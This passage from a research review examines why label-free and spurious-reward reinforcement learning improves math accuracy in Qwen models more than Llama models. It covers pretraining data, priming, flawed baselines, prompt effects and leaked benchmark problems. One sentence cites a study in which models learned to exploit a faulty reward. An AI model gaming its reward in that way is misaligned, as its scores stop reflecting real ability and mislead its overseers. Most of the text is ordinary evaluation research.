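But the formula also gives a loss of 1.75 if only two responses are correct, so by itself it doesn't favour strong models. To separate the two cases, they show that when most responses are correct, more of the loss comes from correct responses that miss a reward, and less from wrong responses that get one. A deeper problem is that the average loss equals the entire gold signal for every *n*, so random rewards never favour correct responses on average. This analysis can explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why accuracy rises.

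Their experiments do show gains outside Qwen. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B improved with random rewards about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve. Without clipping, the Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. Its updates then became too large, and its accuracy dropped sharply around step 150.

That starting score is low for this model. Zuo and colleagues measured 89.6% when allowing about 32,000 tokens per response, while Chen and colleagues allowed only 8,192. Many of the failures under the shorter limit were probably unfinished responses, so training may have made the model more concise rather than better at mathematics.

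Leaked test problems could instead explain all these gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 models recall memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi list clipping, leaks and model strength as competing explanations and consider the question open.

### Continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematics

All this evidence comes from comparing finished models, which differ in many ways at once. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, instead took Llama base models, continued their pretraining on mathematical text, and then applied reinforcement learning. (They are a different group from the two Wang teams mentioned earlier.)

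They first trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B in the same way, using GRPO with the gold reward. Qwen improved on every benchmark, and its responses grew steadily longer. Llama gained little and got worse on GSM8K. It typically began with a boxed answer and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

Next, they trained copies of the Llama model on 20 billion tokens of text from different sources before the reinforcement learning. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of carefully filtered and rewritten mathematical web pages, led to much larger gains from reinforcement learning. Another mathematical collection, FineMath-4plus, led to only marginal gains, and the model kept repeating itself. So the benefit of more mathematics depended on the quality of the text.

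The amount of training also mattered. Checkpoints trained on 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same on ordinary tests, but the one with more training did better after reinforcement learning. As with the OLMo checkpoints of Mao and colleagues, initial accuracy poorly predicted how much a model could gain.

Wang and colleagues trained their final models on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then on 20 billion more in three versions, one with long worked solutions, one with short solutions and one with a mixture. The table shows the 3B models' accuracy before reinforcement learning and how they did afterwards.

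| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.5% | 7.4% | Marginal gains |
| OctoThinker-3B, long solutions | 56.1% | 25.8% | About equal to Qwen2.5-3B |
| OctoThinker-3B, mixture | 64.4% | 30.8% | Slightly behind the long version |
| OctoThinker-3B, short solutions | 63.3% | 31.4% | Slightly behind the long version |

The version that finished with the highest scores had started with the lowest of the three. Its advantage may come partly from a stronger model, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which wrote many of the long solutions that made up 30% of the text in the version's last training stage. Much of the question-and-answer text also came from the same collections as the benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Wang and colleagues found that such similarity between training text and benchmarks makes a noticeable difference.

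### Teaching Llama to check and backtrack

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tried to isolate the useful habits. They used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4, a player can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game depends more on search than on mathematical knowledge.

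Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similarly low accuracy. After 250 steps of training with the gold reward and an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues then had another language model count four behaviors in the responses: checking results, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four more often than both Llama-3.2-3B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

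To test whether the habits cause the improvement, they first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them, a step they call *priming*. The solutions came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results after reinforcement learning were as follows:

- With examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen.
- With examples that had empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama reached only 30% to 35%, about the same as without priming.
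- With examples that showed the habits but reached *wrong* answers, Llama did as well as with correct examples.

So neither longer responses nor correct examples explain the improvement.

Priming used the same game as the test, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general text. They selected one set of mathematical web pages that showed the habits and another that showed few of them, then had a Qwen model rewrite both as questions with reasoning and answers. After Llama trained on 8.3 million tokens of the first set, reinforcement learning raised it to about Qwen's level. The second set, equal in size and format, helped little. These sets were over 20,000 times smaller than the text used to train the OctoThinker models. A small amount of text may be enough to teach a habit, at least for a game that needs little knowledge, but competition mathematics probably requires far more.

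### From gold rewards to majority votes

Both experiments used gold rewards, so they bear on label-free training only indirectly. When backtracking leads to a rare correct answer, a gold reward reinforces the backtracking, but a majority vote does so only if that answer is also the most common one. On Countdown, a vote would also need some way to count different expressions that solve the same puzzle as the same answer. A habit could still help under majority voting if responses that show it give the same answer more often, as responses with code did in the earlier calculation.

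The majority-vote runs by He and colleagues are a more direct test. OctoThinker-8B collapsed in them too, but later than the plain Llama-3.1-8B, so extra mathematical pretraining apparently delays collapse under majority voting without preventing it. Mid-training likewise made OLMo-2-7B more responsive to random rewards in experiments by Mao and colleagues.

### Is "family" more than a label for the training data?

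Both experiments on Llama changed only the models' training text, not their design, and each brought a Llama model to about the level of a Qwen model of the same size. Llama's design therefore can't be the main obstacle. At least with gold rewards, the effect of model family seems to come mostly from training data.

However, the label is imprecise. Shao and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B as having the same pretraining data, yet the Python sentence raised the smaller model's accuracy by 10 points and lowered the larger model's by 19. Extra training also doesn't always make a Llama model behave like a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3.1-8B failed to learn to exploit a faulty reward even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size. Because Qwen's pretraining data isn't public, the experiments can show what kind of text makes Llama respond like Qwen,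 but not whether Qwen's developers used it.

Code reasoning explains perhaps half of the majority-vote gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, according to two rough estimates. The Python sentence alone produced a gain 55% as large, and problems where the model switched to code accounted for 58% of the average gain across rewards. Both estimates may be too high, because the incorrect reward raised MATH-500 accuracy just as much when responses containing code could not receive it.

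Differences in pretraining best explain why some models can gain more from any reward. The quality of the votes probably also mattered for OLMo-2-7B, which improved with the gold reward but not with majority voting.

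## Audits: low baselines, answer format and leaked test problems

A reported gain is the difference between a model's scores before and after training. If researchers measure the untrained model badly, its starting score is too low and the gain looks larger than it was. If the model saw the test problems during pretraining, its scores may reflect memorization more than mathematical ability. Both problems affect Qwen base models more than Llama instruct models, so they could explain part of the difference between families.

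### Corrected starting scores

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven widely shared reinforcement-learning papers with scores for the same models from Qwen's own releases and an independent standardised evaluation. In most of the papers, the reported starting scores were much lower. In several, the trained model did worse than the properly measured untrained one. Chandak and colleagues attribute the low starting scores to ordinary evaluation settings: the prompt, the program that extracts answers, the sampling temperature, the limit on response length, and whether the prompt includes a few solved examples (*few-shot prompting*).

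The seven papers include *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. A second-hand summary, Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, also lists *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, which used majority voting. Two of these papers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for which Chandak and colleagues use a corrected MATH-500 score of 64.3%. The table applies that score to both papers' results. Its last row is approximate.

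| Training reward | Reported start | Corrected start | After training | Reported gain | Gain over corrected start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, Shao and colleagues | 49.4 | 64.3 | 76.5 | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect, same study | 49.4 | 64.3 | 73.5 | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Random, same study | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Format, same study | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 | +13.8 | −1.1 |
| Majority vote, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* | 43 | 64.3 | 78.5 | +35.5 | +14.2 |

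Majority voting loses more than half its gain but keeps 12 to 14 points. The format reward's gain disappears.

A weakness of the correction is that nobody had scored the trained models with the better settings. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the version posted to the discussion site LessWrong, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. Those settings might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, and then the gain would be as large as reported. The auditors agreed that someone should score all the models the same way, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. The reader concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their conclusions, not that the conclusions were false.

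Chandak and colleagues also concede that it isn't entirely fair to compare a trained model given no examples in its prompt with an untrained one given several. But they argue that a method presented as improving reasoning should at least beat changing the prompt, which requires no training.

### One model, five prompts

Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning, using five prompts, and recorded how often their program could extract an answer.

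| Prompt | Accuracy | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's default: reason step by step, box the answer | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The words "Math Problem:" before the problem | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training study | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Long instruction on how to word the last line | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Other random texts did not always help, so the placeholder result may owe something to luck.

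They then trained the model with each prompt, using the same prompt for training and testing. The models with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts ended with similar scores, although they had started up to 14 points apart. For this model, a better prompt raises the starting score much more than the final one, so the gain from training shrinks.

The *chat template*, the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, has a similar effect. Instruct models learn it in training, but base models mostly don't. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested untrained models on MATH-500 with and without the template, generating each answer by always taking the most probable next token.

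| Model | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.8% | 43.6% |

The template lowers the two base models' accuracy by 22 and 28 points, and the instruct models' by no more than five. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is adaptation to the template. Shao and colleagues' majority-vote result is only 4.3 points above the 72.2% baseline, and their random-reward result is slightly below it.

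This also undermines the closest match between the two families. In Zuo and colleagues' test-time runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained more than twice as much as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from almost the same starting score. But without the template, the Qwen model scores 72.2% before training and the Llama model 43.6%. Measured from 72.2%, the Qwen model's rise to 83.4% is about 11 points, less than the Llama model's 15. The two research groups used different sampling settings, so these figures are rough, but the Qwen model could clearly solve more of the problems at the start, despite the similar starting scores.

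### Readable answers and solved problems

Training can raise a model's score by getting it to write answers the scoring program can read or by helping it solve more problems. The prompt experiment gives a rough idea of how much each contributes.

With the default prompt, 21.1% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses had no readable answer. The readable ones were right 62.6% of the time (49.4 out of 78.9). If the unreadable ones were right equally often, reading them all would add about 13 points, half the reported gain from majority voting. This estimate may be too high, since a response that keeps going until it reaches the length limit has probably already gone wrong.

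The placeholder prompt raised accuracy by 19 points but the share of readable answers by only five, so readability can't explain the accuracy gain. Some of what looks like a format effect is therefore a change in how the model works through a problem. Shao and colleagues also doubt that following the format explains much of the difference between prompts.

The balance differs between models. In Qwen2.5-3B, as Zhang and colleagues found, the whole early gain from self-certainty came from formatting.

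Comparing pass@1 with maj@k helps to separate the two effects, because majority votes normally exclude unreadable responses. A model that only learns to finish its answers improves its pass@1 a lot but its maj@k very little. Wilson and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base. But sharpening also produces this pattern, so the comparison can't distinguish format learning from sharpening. It can only show how much of the gain came from problems that the majority vote had previously got wrong.

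### Aligning every model before comparing

Instead of searching for the best prompt, researchers can train every model on the test format and then compare them. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, do this in two steps:

1. The model trains with the gold reward on a single problem with a known answer. For MATH-500, they chose an easy one.
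2. The model trains for 300 steps on the benchmark's own problems with the majority-vote reward, without their answers.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the originally reported scores, the fine-tuned versions beat the base model by an average of 27.07 points. After alignment, the gap almost vanished, and the base model did better than several of the fine-tuned versions. DeepSeek's version, which was trained on a much stronger model's solutions, kept its lead.

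They also report a pair of Llama models, a 3-billion-parameter base model and Oat-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning.

| | MATH-500, reported | MATH-500, aligned | OlympiadBench, reported | OlympiadBench, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Oat-Zero | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

A base model's score rose from 0.6% to 40.5% with one labelled example and its own votes. Low initial accuracy therefore does not reliably predict that label-free training will fail if the model is struggling with the answer format. However, part of the narrowing comes from Oat-Zero, which scored lower after alignment than its reported score. Different evaluation settings could explain the drop, or the extra training may have harmed the model somewhat.

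Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains come from familiarity with the task, not better reasoning. Their method can't fully establish this because its second alignment step is majority-vote training. If such training also improves reasoning, it would close the gap between the base model and the others by teaching the base model what they had already learned. The result does show that, for these models, fine-tuning with correct answers achieved little that one labelled example and majority voting could not.

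On MATH-500, they found that majority voting alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B more than the single labelled example alone. But on clinical cases where the model must name a disease, majority voting alone led Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, with an accuracy of 25.0%. Training on the labelled example first prevented this collapse. The example supplied no medical knowledge beyond one case, so it probably helped mainly by making the first votes meaningful.

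### Problems that Qwen can complete from memory

A better prompt can't correct for test problems the model saw in pretraining. Wu and colleagues looked for such leaks by cutting benchmark problems short and letting models continue the text. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power?", and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B generated a different question.

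The table shows how often models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 32.0% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 41.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 23.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

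The Qwen models completed many older problems but none of the newer ones, as expected if the older ones were in their pretraining data. Larger Qwen3 base models also reproduced more of MATH-500, from 21.8% at 4 billion parameters to 43.6% at 14 billion.

Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the right answer. When given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.4%. This gap partly reflects how weak the Llama base model is at these problems, since it got only 1.6% right when it saw the whole problem. The Llama instruct model, a fairer comparison, correctly answered 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones, so a model can get some right by guessing or because the missing words matter little. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters of its accuracy when the problems were shortened, compared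 with about a third for the Llama instruct model.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (13.3%) when given the full text, and the same number when given only the first 40% of each problem. On AIME 2025, it solved five complete problems and none of the shortened ones. Memorization may therefore account for most of its initial accuracy of 12.9% on AIME 2024 in the experiments of Zuo and colleagues, which guessing can't explain.

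### Why memory looks like a strong prior

Suppose a model recalls the answer to a leaked problem in 40% of its responses, and the other 60% ramble or end in scattered wrong answers. The recalled answer wins the vote and becomes the label, which is correct, and training moves the model towards giving that answer every time. A model that worked out the answer in 40% of its responses would produce the same votes and rewards. The two models would have the same initial accuracy, label accuracy and gain, so you could only tell them apart by testing them on new problems.

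If a model has already seen the training problems, its majority labels will be more accurate than they would be on new material. Having seen the test problems can raise its scores even when the labels are wrong, because any reward that teaches it to finish its responses in the expected format also means that more of its remembered answers are counted as correct. Wu and colleagues use leaked test problems to explain the gains from random rewards. They argue that clipping strengthens whatever is already probable, and remembered answers already have high probability.

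Separate training and test sets don't protect against leaked test problems. Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote training corrected some wrong majorities on MATH-500, which they didn't use for that training. But their model, Qwen3-4B-Base, can complete about a fifth of MATH-500 from memory, so some of those corrections could be recall.

Memorization can't fully explain Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results either. The model stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in benchmark problems, even though memorized answers would then have been wrong.

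### Newly generated arithmetic

To remove leaks altogether, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds arithmetic expressions at random from integers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions that take five steps to evaluate and tested it on 300 others, then repeated the experiment with ten-step expressions.

Many answers have long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, and a model almost never gets every digit right. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the usual gold reward with one that gives partial credit:

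$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here *a* is the model's answer, *b* the correct one and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 to the problem above scores 0.9998. Answering 8580 scores about 0.5, because the absolute error is more than 1 but the relative error is small.

With this reward the model improved steadily, and its typical response became better than the best of 16 responses from the untrained model. Random rewards and wrong majority labels produced small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these gains faded on the ten-step ones. An inverted reward, which punished correct answers, quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved similarly but never passed the best of 16 responses it gave before training, even with correct rewards.

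The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Wu and colleagues draw. They take it as proof that leaks, not Qwen's skill at mathematics, explain the gains from spurious rewards, but long decimal arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty. A model that can't run code gains little by switching to Python here, and a better answer format doesn't help when the calculation is too long for the model. A fairer test would use new problems in the style of MATH-500. The experiment also left out ordinary majority voting and tested only labels known to be wrong, so it provides little evidence about how well label-free training works on clean problems.

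As further evidence, they compared each model's responses before and after training. With random rewards, the overlap in wording (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on the five-step arithmetic. The gap was similar with correct rewards, at 0.56 and 0.23. Most of the difference therefore comes from the type of problem and isn't specific to rewards that might trigger recall.

### AIME 2025

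The 2025 AIME contest is closer to a fair test because it has the same form as the leaked 2024 contest but took place after the release of every model that Shao and colleagues trained. On AIME 2024, spurious rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about two thirds as much as the gold reward did, but on AIME 2025 the gold reward was clearly ahead.

Majority voting gained at most 4.5 points on these newer problems, which the model could not have seen. Shao and colleagues suggest that spurious rewards mostly bring out existing knowledge, which is less useful on unfamiliar problems. That knowledge could include memorised answers as well as familiar methods. They also discount differences below about two points because the problem set is so small.

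Among the non-Qwen models, only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved noticeably on the AIME sets, and only with the gold and majority-vote rewards. Leaked test problems probably don't explain this improvement, because if they did, spurious rewards should have raised its scores too.

### Gains that leaks can't explain

Several results conflict with the claim that gains disappear on clean problems. He et al. found that training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards at first matched or beat training with gold rewards, on AIME 2025 as well as on older contests. A leak probably doesn't explain the AIME 2025 result, even though Alibaba released Qwen3 after that contest. When given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters could not complete any of them, and the smaller 1.7B model is unlikely to have memorized more.

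Mao and colleagues saw gains from random rewards on synthetic problems. This contradicts the arithmetic results of Wu and colleagues, although a study with few runs could easily miss such gains. The gains also make random rewards an unreliable test for leaked problems, because a model that improves with them may simply have learned useful methods.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes the unusual training effects to how well a model already handles the task, because the effects did not depend on leaks. The study checked for leaks and measured pass@k on several combinations of model and task. Qwen2.5 had strong initial ability in mathematics, with possible leaks. On two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark, both models tested had strong initial ability without signs of leaks. Chen and colleagues also reported gains from random rewards on a Llama model, and their explanation does not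 require leaked answers.

### Which results hold up

The next table applies both kinds of audit to the main MATH-500 results and to the early AIME 2025 gain. "Better start" means the highest comparable score for the untrained model in any of these studies.

| Result | Gain over the better start | Could leaks explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority vote, Shao and colleagues | 4 points | Yes |
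| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random reward, same study | None | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, test-time training, Zuo and colleagues | 11 points | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, majority vote, Shao and colleagues | None | Unlikely |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, test-time training, Zuo and colleagues | 15 points | Unlikely |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base on AIME 2025, early in training, He and colleagues | Not tested | Unlikely |

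The audits cast the least doubt on the test-time gain on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is outside the model family with the most publicised results. Zuo and colleagues measured a higher starting score for it than the other two groups did, and Llama shows little sign of having memorised MATH-500. No one has done a comparable check of the gains Zuo and colleagues reported on Mistral models.

Zuo and colleagues trained on the test problems, so the Llama model might have adapted to those 500 questions specifically. Wang and Heckel tested this with their own two-step method. They trained several models, including two smaller Llama instruct models, on half of MATH-500 and measured accuracy on both halves. Accuracy was almost as high on the unseen half as on the training half.
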